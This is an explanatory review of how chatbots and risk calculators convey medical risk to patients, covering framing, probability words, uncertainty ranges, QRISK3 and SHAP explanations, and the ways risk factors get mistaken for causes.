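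There is only poor evidence that heart age motivates people, as it is meant to. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that it worries people more than a percentage does. Two findings from one study showed an effect, and two others did not. They also note that there is no single accepted calculator. In two experiments on intentions, people responded less strongly to a change in "effective age" than to a relative reduction in risk. A third found no difference between heart age and percentages. A chatbot that gives a heart age may therefore alarm people without making them more likely to act.

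### The chance of staying well

An 8% chance of a heart attack or stroke can also be described as a 92% chance of avoiding both. Psychologists call the choice between these descriptions gain or loss framing. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that a bad event seems more likely when the text gives the chance that it will happen rather than the chance of avoiding it. Four of the eight findings showed this effect, and the other four showed no effect. The evidence was stronger for good events, such as a vaccine working. In all 11 of those findings, success seemed more likely when the text gave the chance of success rather than failure.

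The wording of a drug's benefit can also influence doctors. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* describes an experiment in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman deciding whether to take a drug. When the question described the drug as cutting her ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% of the doctors said yes. When it described the same drug as raising her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% said yes.

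That gap is too large to attribute to framing alone. The second wording replaced death with survival, but it also replaced a relative figure with two absolute ones. A fairer test would compare survival rising from "98% to 99%" with the risk of death falling from "2% to 1%".

### What LLMs take "rare" and "common" to mean

Patients also ask chatbots what probability words mean, perhaps after reading them in a leaflet or a doctor's letter. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) put simulated patient questions about ten of these words to four LLMs in March 2025. They varied how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious. The first experiment used ordinary questions, with 800 prompts for each model. The second added an instruction to answer with a single number.

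With ordinary questions, the models often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 left it out 93% to 94% of the time, Grok 2.0 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%. The models gave numbers even less often when the condition was severe or the patient sounded anxious. For anxious questions, Grok left the number out 91% of the time and Claude 43%. Answers to anxious patients were 69% longer on average and slightly easier to read. These patients were the least likely to learn what the word they had asked about meant, though a kind, simple answer may be what a frightened person needs first.

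The table gives the percentages from the second experiment for mild conditions and calm patients. The figures for laypeople are averages from the earlier review by Andreadis and colleagues.

| Word | European label | Lay readers | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
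| Common | 1–10 | 58.7 | 38.5 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 16.5 |
| Very common | 10 or more | 60.1 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 |
| Unlikely | none | 17.7 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| Possible | none | 43.3 | 24.7 | 55.5 | 13.8 | 26.2 |
| Likely | none | 71.9 | 67.5 | 74.2 | 66.8 | 67.8 |

The models agreed with one another and with lay readers on "unlikely" and "likely", but for "common" and "possible" the highest answer was about four times the lowest. Claude gave "common" and "uncommon" nearly the same probability, and both were lower than its probability for "unlikely". Most answers also changed when the condition was severe or the patient was anxious, although a word on a drug label has the same meaning for every reader.

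Jackson and colleagues warn that chatbots may amplify patients' misunderstandings, but the averages for the drug-label words suggest a milder problem. Only Gemini's figure for "common" was further from the official meaning than the lay average. Someone who takes "rare" to mean 10% and asks a chatbot will be told it means about 4%, which is closer to the official meaning but still 40 times its upper limit.

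All four models are now old. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) found in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* that the newer GPT-5.4 did almost perfectly on the opposite task, choosing a word for a given probability, but most of the eight other models they tested did poorly.

### Numbers that disappear from summaries

LLMs can also leave out numbers they have been given. Ahamed, Ash and Matthews, in *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, asked ChatGPT-4 in December 2024 to explain the risks of six medical procedures, including chemotherapy, mammography and liver biopsy, to an average patient. For each procedure, they had a patient article from Harvard Health and a scientific paper that contained percentages. They compared four conditions.

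When given only the patient article, ChatGPT simplified the text and added reassurance, such as a promise that the doctor would monitor the patient closely. It removed every percentage when given only the scientific paper. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients and fatigue in 90%, but ChatGPT wrote that patients "may feel very tired or weak", which could equally describe a 5% risk.

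In the other two conditions, ChatGPT had both documents. When the request was the same as before, it used none of the 50 items that the researchers had marked in the papers (30 numbers, 13 extra side effects and 7 research findings). When the request named both files and allowed ChatGPT to include useful details from the paper, it used 47, including 27 of the 30 numbers. GPT-5 gave nearly the same results.

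The large difference between 0% and 94% comes from a small test. The researchers did not repeat trials within a model version, and a second person checked only the chemotherapy scoring. They also did not test whether patients understood the versions with numbers any better. The study concerned the risks of procedures, which an LLM may treat differently from a prediction about the user. Still, it shows that a chatbot connected to a good source may not give the patient the number, particularly if its instructions ask only for something easy to understand.

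### Questions that lean one way

The user's wording matters too. A worried person may ask "Is my risk dangerously high?" and a hopeful one "My risk isn't that high, is it?" Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of framing for treatments in *This Treatment Works, Right?* They asked eight LLMs paired questions, such as "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?", and supplied the same clinical trial summaries for both. The LLMs were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each answer meant that the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, left it unchanged or had an uncertain effect.

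When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the two answers reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time. When they asked one positive and one negative question, agreement fell to 72.0%. These figures don't measure how often the answers were right, since two matching answers can both misread the trials.

The framing effect is real but modest. In some ways it is more troubling that almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed even though the question and the evidence were identical. Framing mattered more in longer conversations, where the simulated user mentioned a friend's experience and then pressed for agreement. The share of pairs that agreed fell from 78.4% to 70.7% in these conversations. Plain and technical language gave similar results, so using everyday words was no disadvantage in this respect.

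A user would find the problem hard to spot, because paired answers with opposite framing cited almost the same studies and used much the same language as pairs with identical framing. It is unknown whether answers about a person's own risk shift in the same way, but a chatbot can describe the same 8% risk as "only 8%" or "as much as 8%".

### Better wording, and the evidence for it

The best-supported remedy is to put a number beside every probability word. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment in which people who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who saw words and numbers. The difference was greatest for low probabilities, and many disease predictions are low. Tailoring the risks to the reader made estimates less accurate when the text used words alone, but not when it included numbers. Chatbots tailor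 almost everything they write, so they may cause the same loss of accuracy if they leave out the numbers.

Most people also seem to want numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words. Ancker and colleagues, however, find only weak evidence of stable preferences.

Standards for patient decision aids (leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments) go further. According to *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, they call for stating which people and what period a figure covers, using the same denominator and time period for every comparison, and giving both the chance that the event happens and the chance that it doesn't. These rules address the mistakes that the 8% and 3% examples can cause, but they rest partly on expert judgment. Fourteen specialists decided on the advice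 in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* by consensus, because the literature was too broad for a systematic review. There is little direct evidence for giving both chances. In one good experiment that Benda and colleagues include, people answered questions no better with charts of both survival and deaths than with charts of survival alone.

Pictures help if they show the whole group. There is strong evidence that a chart of 100 figures with 8 colored in makes the risk look slightly smaller than the number alone does, and that a row of only the 8 affected people makes it look larger. Adding the full chart to "8 in 100" doesn't change people's impression of the risk, and charts make differences easier to calculate, so including one has little downside for a chatbot that can display images.

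LLMs also need explicit instructions. Ahamed and colleagues' results suggest that developers should name the source of the figures and tell the model to use them. Demanding a number is not enough. When Jackson and colleagues did so in their second experiment, the models gave numbers that were far from the official meanings. The safest method is probably to have ordinary software insert the calculated risk into a prewritten sentence. Yun and colleagues did not test a remedy for leaning questions, but a fixed sentence would at least keep the central figure the same however the user phrases the question.

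A chatbot could tell the woman whose sister had breast cancer, "Out of 1,000 women your age with your history, about 30 will develop breast cancer in the next five years and about 970 will not." It could add that about 15 in 1,000 similar women without an affected sister will develop it over the same five years.

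## How the uncertainty of a prediction is explained

A chatbot might tell the woman with the affected sister that her risk is 30 in 1,000 and add that this figure is uncertain. She could take this to mean that nobody knows whether she will be one of the 30, or that the true number might be 20 or 40. It could also mean that the risk model was built on women unlike her, or that it leaves out something important, such as how much she drinks. All of these can be true at once. A larger study would reduce only the uncertainty about the number, and nobody could predict whether she will be one of the 30.

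### Chance, imprecision, different people and missing information

Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatory and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a coin that someone has tossed and covered. The coin already shows heads or tails, and anyone who looked would know which.

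Imprecision is epistemic uncertainty, which arises here because developers build a model from a limited number of people, and a different sample would have given slightly different risks. They can measure it by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample at random from their own data (some people appear more than once, others not at all), rebuilding the model, recalculating one person's risk and repeating the process thousands of times. The range they report covers the middle 95% of the results. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one built from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them. The model built from 500 patients gave one patient a 24% risk of dying, with a range of about 8% to 58%, which is too wide to be much use to a doctor.

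A risk estimate with a narrow range can still be wrong if the model was built on different people. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. For new patients whose risk was estimated at 20%, the actual risk was probably between 25% and 45%.

A prediction may be based on people from an earlier decade, when the risk was different. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 3.9 million patients in England and found that rates of heart disease and stroke fell by about 4% a year between 1998 and 2015. At that rate, a 10% risk would fall to roughly 7% in ten years. In England, doctors consider prescribing a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, when a patient's risk reaches 10%. The paper estimated that a model that allowed for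 the trend, along with some smaller changes, would move almost 3.8 million people from above that level to below it.

The same study shows how much missing information can matter. The researchers first built a model with the inputs of QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, and selected the women whose predicted risk was 9% to 10%. Because the data were plentiful, the average range for imprecision was only 9.1% to 9.9%. They then added other information from the women's records, such as anxiety, alcohol abuse and the number of prescriptions. The new predicted risks for 95% of these women ranged from 7.7% to 16.1%. After the researchers also accounted for the calendar year, the region and better estimates of missing values, the range was 4.4% to 16.3%.

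None of these models was clearly the best, since each gave the higher risk to the woman who fell ill sooner in about 86% or 87% of pairs. The records lacked data on diet and exercise, so the real spread is probably wider. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* reports that QRISK3 predictions for individuals also changed substantially once the researchers accounted for differences between medical practices.

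A chatbot can mislead patients by reporting the range that a calculator most easily supplies, because that range covers only imprecision. A woman who reads "9.5%, with a range of 9.1% to 9.9%" will reasonably conclude that her risk is known almost exactly. For a model built on data from millions of people, giving that range without further explanation may be worse than giving no range.

### Two predictions of 5%

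Imprecision can make the same headline figure firm or shaky. Statisticians often describe it with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible risk is. Two numbers fix its shape. The mode, *m*, is the most plausible risk, and the concentration, *k*, works like the number of people behind the estimate. The curve's two standard parameters are

α = *m*(*k* − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − *m*)(*k* − 2) + 1

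Suppose two models each give a man a 5% risk of heart attack or stroke over ten years. Then *m* is 0.05 for both, but *k* is 50 for one and 950 for the other.

| Concentration | α | β | Most plausible risk | Average risk | Middle 95% of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 | 46.6 | 5% | 6.8% | 1.7% to 15.2% |
| 950 | 48.4 | 901.6 | 5% | 5.1% | 3.8% to 6.6% |

The shaky prediction is about what someone with no prior opinion would believe after following 48 similar men, two or three of whom fell ill. The firm one is about what they would believe after following 948 such men, about 47 of whom fell ill. The man can be confident from the firm prediction that his risk is below the 10% threshold for a statin, whereas the shaky one leaves about a one in six chance that it is above.

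The averages differ because a risk can't fall below zero, so the curve for the less certain prediction has a long tail on the high side. If 100 men had risks spread along that curve, about seven would fall ill, not five. A chatbot that says "5%" in both cases therefore hides the uncertainty and understates the risk. Riley and colleagues describe a man who wanted a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The model's equation gave 5.1%, but the average over his uncertainty distribution was 4.7%, so his decision could change depending on which figure he was given.

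### How LLMs describe firm and shaky predictions

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues included both of these curves among the 100 simulated predictions in their July 2026 test of nine LLMs. They made the 100 curves by combining ten modes, from 5% to 95%, with ten concentrations, from 50 to 950. They drew 100 numbers from each curve and put them in a prompt, to imitate a risk model that outputs many possible risks instead of one. The LLM had to choose one of seven likelihood words, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven uncertainty words, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

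The prompts presented the numbers in six contexts: cancer, a severe allergic reaction to a drug, floods, gambling, restaurants and sightings of the northern lights. In the cancer version, the LLM played a doctor deciding whether to start chemotherapy. The researchers repeated every prompt ten times at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM picks its words.

They scored each model by comparing its answers in pairs. Whenever the model had used different words for two predictions, they checked whether the stronger word went with the higher number (the mode for likelihood, the concentration for certainty). A pair earned 1 point if it did, 0.5 if the numbers were equal and 0 if it did not. The final score was

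(points ÷ pairs) × log(words used) ÷ log(7)

where the last part lowers the score of a model that uses only some of the seven words.

| Model | Likelihood score | Uncertainty score | Repeated uncertainty answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 60% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 89% |
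| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 79% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 49% |

GPT-5.4 did about equally well with likelihood words in every context. To describe uncertainty, all the models, including GPT-5.4, used a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", no matter how certain or uncertain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent, so asking it again would not have helped.

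The researchers suspected that the models had trouble working out the spread from 100 raw numbers, so they reran the test with the mode and concentration stated in the prompt. No model improved, and GPT-5.4's scores stayed the same. They concluded that the models have difficulty choosing the right word for a known quantity. They may be right, but a concentration of 950 is an obscure way to express certainty. They did not test a plain range such as "3.8% to 6.6%", which a developer would be more likely to give a chatbot.

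The formula is also a major reason the uncertainty scores are low. A model that used only two of the seven words could not score above 0.36, even if it sorted every prediction correctly, while a model that picked from all seven at random would score about 0.5. GPT-5.4's score of 0.37 therefore doesn't mean that it was worse than guessing at telling more certain predictions from less certain ones.

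Concentration is a debatable measure of certainty, too. A 45% prediction with a concentration of 750 has a wider spread than a 5% prediction with a concentration of 250, yet the test treated the 45% prediction as more certain. An LLM that based its answer on the spread of the numbers it was given would lose points for a sensible answer. When the researchers rescored the answers by variance, which measures spread, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3 32B from 0.33 to 0.54. Both scores are still well below GPT-5.4's score for likelihood, though even a perfect sorting with four of the words would get only 0.71.

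Cerda-Mardini and colleagues acknowledge that some of the caution may be appropriate, since their score penalizes a model for avoiding extreme words about cancer. There was little reason to use those words in the test. Even the least certain predictions were not very vague (for instance, a 45% risk with a range of about 32% to 59%), so "completely uncertain" would not have suited any of them.

Someone who reads "somewhat certain" can't tell whether a 5% risk could be 15%. Six of the nine models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and ChatGPT's health feature uses models newer than GPT-5.4, which may do better. Until somebody tests those newer models, developers would be wise to have the chatbot show the numerical range.

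### What patients ask about a prediction

In *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, an early proposal for explaining uncertainty, Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024) recommended telling patients how well the model performs overall, how much confidence to place in the prediction about them, how the model reached it, and what the model leaves out.

They illustrated the first two with a simple model of heart disease, built from the records of 2,279 people in an Australian health study. It used a short series of questions to sort people into "low risk" and "high risk", and it was right 92% of the time. One route to "low risk" was based on 1,519 people and another on only 19. A patient on either route could truthfully be told that the model was 92% accurate, although one route had far more evidence behind it. An accuracy figure can also hide the most serious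 error: telling someone who will develop heart disease that their risk is low.

The proposal's measure of confidence was less convincing. It treated a p-value of 0 as 100% confidence in the prediction. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no real pattern, not the probability that a prediction is right, so a chatbot that presented it this way would mislead people. No patients or doctors had tried the heart-disease explanations.

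The borrowed phrase "unknown knowns" refers to what the model leaves out, including things the patient knows. The Australian data contained no genetic information, for example, so a patient whose father had heart disease would want to know whether the prediction still applied.

*Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) studied a public website that estimates a couple's chance of having a baby through fertility treatment. It analyzed 62 feedback forms that 48 patients and 14 health professionals submitted between 2020 and 2024. All the professionals said they understood the results, but 22% of the patients had difficulty.

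Apart from display problems, patients who wrote comments most often wondered why the tool had no question about something they considered important. One woman with severe endometriosis, a disease of the tissue that lines the womb, assumed that her real chance of a birth was lower than the figure she saw. The developers had considered endometriosis and left it out because it did not help to predict a birth, but the website did not mention this. Another woman was having treatment because her partner was a woman, so a question about how long she had been trying to conceive made no sense for her.

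The researchers distinguish four possible answers to the question "why didn't it ask about my condition?":

- The developers tested the condition and it made no difference.
- Earlier research had already shown that it was unimportant.
- It matters, but the data included too few people who had it.
- The developers never considered it, perhaps because nobody knew its effect when they built the model.

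A patient who gets the first answer can rely on the figure as much as anyone else can. The third and fourth answers are reasons to trust it less. An LLM can write any of the four fluently, but it can't tell from the risk figure which one is true, so developers would have to give it a record of what they tested and why they left things out.

The researchers also surveyed 11 people with experience of fertility treatment and interviewed four of them. Only one person raised the model's accuracy unprompted, but when the survey offered a list of questions, 8 of the 11 chose one about the model's performance or its data. People may care about accuracy without knowing how to ask about it, so a chatbot that explains accuracy only when asked may never explain it. The study was small, most of the people surveyed had postgraduate degrees, and fertility treatment differs from a disease that may be decades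 away. Still, a woman who enters her details into a breast cancer calculator may well have similar questions, such as why it never asked about her drinking.

### Whether to tell patients about the uncertainty

Riley and colleagues argue that every risk model should calculate its uncertainty, partly so that doctors and regulators can reject models that are too uncertain to use. The patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. One member recalled a consultant giving a family member with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, a 70% chance of survival. This person said that knowing the range around that figure might have led to different treatment, but accepted that some families would not want the information.

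Yet Riley and colleagues do not recommend telling every patient about this uncertainty. "Of 100 people like you, 30 will die within five years" already expresses chance, and a range around the 30 adds a second layer of uncertainty that can confuse people. If someone has to decide today whether to take a drug, the decision depends on the average of the distribution, however wide the range. The range becomes useful when they could wait, have another test or look for a better model.

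Evidence is mixed on whether giving a risk as a range makes people worry more. Van der Bles and colleagues describe focus groups in which 48 American adults considered a colon cancer risk of "9%" or "somewhere between 5% and 13%". The range worried most of them more, but others felt less worried or saw no difference. *Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiments that followed. A range in text increased worry and made the risk seem larger, while a range in a bar graph reduced worry and made the risk seem smaller. A further experiment found no difference between text alone and text with a graph. Optimistic people worried less when they saw a range.

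In the first of those experiments the range replaced the single figure, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that gives both. Including a best estimate probably helps, but it doesn't prevent all misunderstanding. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which more people understood that the middle of a range was more likely than the ends when they also saw a best estimate. In another study they cite, people read that the most likely cancer risk was 1 in a million but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half of them thought the highest number was the correct one.

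Telling people that a prediction is uncertain does not necessarily reduce their trust in it. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, many people assumed that a personal risk score was uncertain and did not seem to trust it less as a result. Some thought it was unnecessary to show a range. Doubts about the accuracy of the underlying data did seem to reduce trust, which suggests that people care more about where a figure comes from than about its margin of error. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* found that frank explanations worried some people and reassured others, although it studied doctors' diagnoses, not risk models.

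Chance is hard to convey by any method. To show that nobody can predict who will fall ill, some researchers have tried charts that scatter the figures representing affected people among the unaffected ones, or that move the figures around. *Representing randomness in the communication of individualized cancer risk estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2012) found that showing randomness made people feel less sure about the risk, particularly when the chart moved. Their uncertainty may be accurate, but a later review, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found no sign that animated randomness improved communication.

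The design of a chart may matter less than developers expect. In *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021) showed 1,300 people in Britain a fictional woman's BRCA1 result, which put her risk of ovarian cancer at about 2 to 5 in 8. Some people saw the range only in words, and others also saw a row of icons that marked it with gray shading, a gradient or arrows. The three designs worked equally well, and people who saw any of them remembered the numbers slightly better. But every version included a range, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off with a single number.

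These studies mostly measured worry, impressions and memory, and there is little evidence on whether knowing the range leads to better decisions. The strongest reason to give the range is that it could change what someone does next. Riley and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a man's risk of prostate cancer at 0.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might decide that even a 10% risk does not justify a biopsy. A healthy man of 40 might want another test before he relies on the 0.5%.

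## How risk factors are mistaken for causes

According to QRISK3, a 60-year-old man who has never smoked and takes tablets for high blood pressure might have an 11.6% risk of heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. If he asks a chatbot why his risk is so high, it could correctly answer that his treatment raised the figure, because QRISK3 gives 10% for an otherwise identical man who has the same blood pressure without tablets. The patient might conclude that the tablets are harming his heart and stop taking them, which would be dangerous because trials have shown that these tablets prevent heart attacks and strokes.

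The chatbot explained how QRISK3 calculated the man's risk, but he wanted to know what was endangering his heart and what he could do about it.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The best-known method of feature attribution, SHAP, adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the prediction as a sum:

prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the average prediction for a reference group, and each other term is the contribution of one input. To find the contributions, SHAP starts from the average, adds the person's inputs one at a time and records how much each one moves the prediction. The order affects these amounts, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

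Suppose the average prediction is 8% and the model has only two inputs, smoking and blood-pressure treatment. For one patient, the prediction is 12% given only that he smokes, 9% given only that he is on treatment, and 14% given both. Smoking adds 4 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 4.5. Treatment adds 1 or 2 points, so its value is 1.5. The total is 8 + 4.5 + 1.5, or 14%.

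The amounts always add up to the prediction, even for a model that uses shoe size, so the explanation can look complete without identifying any causes. SHAP needs only the model and the reference data, so it can't show what would happen to the patient if he stopped smoking or stopped his tablets. Some software calculates the sum on a logarithmic scale, and a chatbot that reads those contributions as percentage points will misstate them.

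A chatbot's wording can hide the difference between what raised a risk estimate and what causes the disease. Imrie and colleagues connected an LLM to SHAP and to a second heart-risk model they had built with machine learning. In one of their examples, the model gives a woman a 4.2% risk, which they describe as "primarily caused by" her age and family history. This is accurate for the estimate, because those inputs raised it, but a patient would probably take it as a statement about her heart. Family history is a mixed case because it reflects shared habits as well as shared genes, some of which do cause disease.

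### Why tablets raise the score

QRISK3 has an input called "treated hypertension", which Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) define in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* as a diagnosis of high blood pressure plus treatment with at least one drug. A "yes" therefore means that the patient's blood pressure was once high enough for a doctor to prescribe tablets, which today's reading does not show. Changing the answer to "no" gives the risk for someone who may never have needed tablets, so it doesn't show how going without them would affect this patient's risk.

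The researchers chose inputs that improved the prediction, whether or not those inputs caused the disease. They kept a new yes-or-no factor if it was statistically significant and was associated with a risk at least 10% higher or lower after accounting for the other inputs.

In the code that ClinRisk (2017) published for QRISK3, the treatment input multiplies a 40-year-old man's underlying rate of heart disease and stroke by 1.84 and a 40-year-old woman's by 1.86. The multipliers fall to 1.18 and 1.23 at age 60, and to 1.09 and 1.13 at 70. A chatbot that explained these figures as effects of the tablets would frighten 40-year-olds most.

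An invented example shows how a helpful drug can look harmful. Of 2,000 men with high blood pressure, half have a severe form and half a mild form.

| | Risk on tablets | Risk without tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 16% (800 men) | 20% (200 men) |
| Mild | 4% (200 men) | 5% (800 men) |
| All | 13.6% (1,000 men) | 8% (1,000 men) |

The tablets cut the risk by a fifth in both groups, but the men on tablets have a higher risk overall because most of them have severe high blood pressure. A model whose only input was whether a man took tablets would predict the risks in the bottom row, and its predictions would be well calibrated.

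Statisticians write the bottom-left figure as P(disease | tablets), the probability of disease among people observed to take tablets. The probability if everyone took them is P(disease | do(tablets)), where "do" marks an intervention. When severity is the only thing that influences both treatment and disease, the second figure is

P(disease | do(tablets)) = Σ P(disease | tablets, severity) × P(severity)

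where the sum covers each level of severity. Half the men have each form, so this is half of 16% plus half of 4%, or 10%. Without tablets it would be half of 20% plus half of 5%, or 12.5%. The intervention effect is therefore a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, although the men on tablets have a risk 5.6 points higher than the others.

### Quitting is not the same as never having smoked

Smoking does cause heart disease, but a chatbot can still misstate the benefit of quitting. QRISK3 has five smoking categories. The figures below come from running the published code for the untreated 60-year-old man and changing only his smoking category.

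| Smoking category | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| Never smoked | 10.0% |
| Former smoker | 11.4% |
| 1 to 9 cigarettes a day | 14.4% |
| 10 to 19 a day | 15.3% |
| 20 or more a day | 16.5% |

If a man who smokes 20 cigarettes a day asks how quitting would change his risk, a chatbot might change his QRISK3 smoking category to "never smoked" and report a drop of 6.5 percentage points. But quitting would make him a former smoker, and changing the category to "former smoker" gives a drop of 5.1 points. The chatbot's answer is therefore more than a quarter too large by QRISK3's figures.

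His risk may be higher than even 11.4% for the first few years after he quits, because the ex-smoker category combines people who quit last month with people who quit decades ago. GPnotebook, a reference site for health professionals, warns that risk tools may underestimate the risk of people who have recently stopped smoking. He still has strong reasons to quit, but the chatbot shouldn't promise that his risk will fall to that of someone who has never smoked.

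### Biopsies and missing conditions

Cancer models also use markers that are not causes. The Gail model gives a higher breast cancer risk to women who have had biopsies, but removing a small sample of tissue doesn't cause cancer. Doctors order biopsies when they find a lump or something unusual on a scan, and women with such findings have a higher risk on average even if the sample contains no cancer. A woman who hears that her two biopsies raise her risk might refuse a third that could find a cancer early.

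The opposite mistake is to assume that a condition is harmless because the model doesn't use it. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues left HIV out of QRISK3 because its association with heart disease was not statistically significant in their data. Yet GPnotebook warns that tools like QRISK3 may underestimate risk in people treated for HIV. A chatbot can correctly say that HIV does not change a QRISK3 score, but it would be wrong to say that HIV has no effect on the heart.

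### A chart that made age "protective"

In *An explainable machine learning framework for cardiovascular risk prediction using structured health data*, Paul and Syed Masood (2026) trained several models on about 70,000 patient records and used SHAP to explain them. One chart breaks down a single patient's prediction, and they describe that patient's weight as a risk factor and age and blood pressure as "protective factors".

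The patient was presumably younger and had lower blood pressure than average. SHAP measures how much each factor moves a prediction away from the average prediction, so these values would lower the predicted risk. But "age is protective" sounds as if growing older prevents heart disease. A chatbot could avoid the confusion by writing "your risk is lower partly because you are younger than most people in the data".

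About 46% of the patients in these records had cardiovascular disease, and the researchers added artificial cases during training to even out the numbers with and without it. Someone could therefore be far below the average prediction and still have a high risk by any ordinary standard.

The same paper ranks the ten inputs by their importance to each of three models. Smoking came ninth in all three, ahead of only alcohol. Paul and Syed Masood take this agreement as a sign that the patterns are in the data. They may be right, but models trained on the same records will also learn the same misleading patterns. The records show who already had heart disease, not who developed it later, and some of those patients may have quit smoking after their diagnosis, which would make smoking look less harmful than it is. A patient who saw the ranking might well decide that quitting was not worth the effort.

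The researchers acknowledge that their explanations lack a causal basis, but they also suggest using them to explain lifestyle changes to patients, which would require one.

### Recalculating the risk with one input changed

In one sample conversation with Imrie and colleagues' QRISK3 system, the user asks what would happen if the patient's systolic blood pressure fell to normal. The LLM reruns QRISK3 with the lower value and reports the new risk. The researchers say this lets clinicians and patients see the potential impact of such changes.

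The system recalculated the score correctly for all ten test questions of this type. GPT-4 alone, which had no calculator, wrote in nine of its ten answers that the effect would depend on the risk model, which was true but unhelpful.

Blood pressure is one of the better inputs for a what-if recalculation, because it is a known cause of heart disease and trials have tested the effect of lowering it. Even so, the result depends on what else the chatbot changes. Suppose the untreated 60-year-old with a 10% risk starts taking tablets, and his systolic pressure falls by 10 points. If the chatbot changes only his blood pressure, QRISK3 gives 9.1%. If it also records that he is now on treatment, QRISK3 gives 10.6%, so the tablets seem to have raised his risk. His pressure would have to fall by more than 16 points before the second method showed any benefit.

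Neither figure measures the effect of the tablets, because QRISK3 compares different people, and some of those with lower readings have never had high blood pressure. The first answer is still defensible if the chatbot words it as a statement about the calculator: "QRISK3 estimates a 9.1% risk for a man like you who is not on treatment and whose blood pressure is 10 points lower."

"Your risk would fall to 9.1%" is a much stronger claim. It requires that the input is a cause of the disease and that the model accounts for anything that influences both. If changing the input would change other things about the patient, the calculation has to include those changes. The new combination of values also has to resemble those of people in the model's data. Developers can check the estimate against trials, and where the two disagree, the chatbot should use the trial result.

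### When losing weight raised the displayed risk

In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) of the University of Waterloo in Canada gave 15 people a sample patient's data and asked them to imagine it was their own. The interface, which had no chatbot, showed the patient's predicted risk of type 2 diabetes beside the population average, with a chart of the inputs that had pushed the prediction up or down. Users could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status, and a machine-learning model recalculated the predicted risk.

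Lowering the weight could raise the displayed risk. One participant had expected the risk to fall with the weight, "but it goes up". Another lost confidence because smoking had no effect and some different weights gave the same result. A third planned to look up whether the effect of weight was real.

The researchers point out that the interface changed the weight but left cholesterol fixed, although weight can affect cholesterol. The new values may therefore have described a patient unlike anyone in the training data, for whom the model's predictions were unreliable. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by letting cholesterol change as well. They recommend linking related inputs and letting users try out changes in diet or exercise instead. The interface would then need estimates of how much a given diet changes weight, cholesterol and the model's other inputs, and a risk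 model doesn't contain them.

The participants were friends, classmates and relatives of people in the researchers' circle. Their average age was 28, and most had a background in science or technology. The study therefore can't show how many patients would be misled. But the strange effect of weight came from the model and the interface, so it did not depend on who took part.

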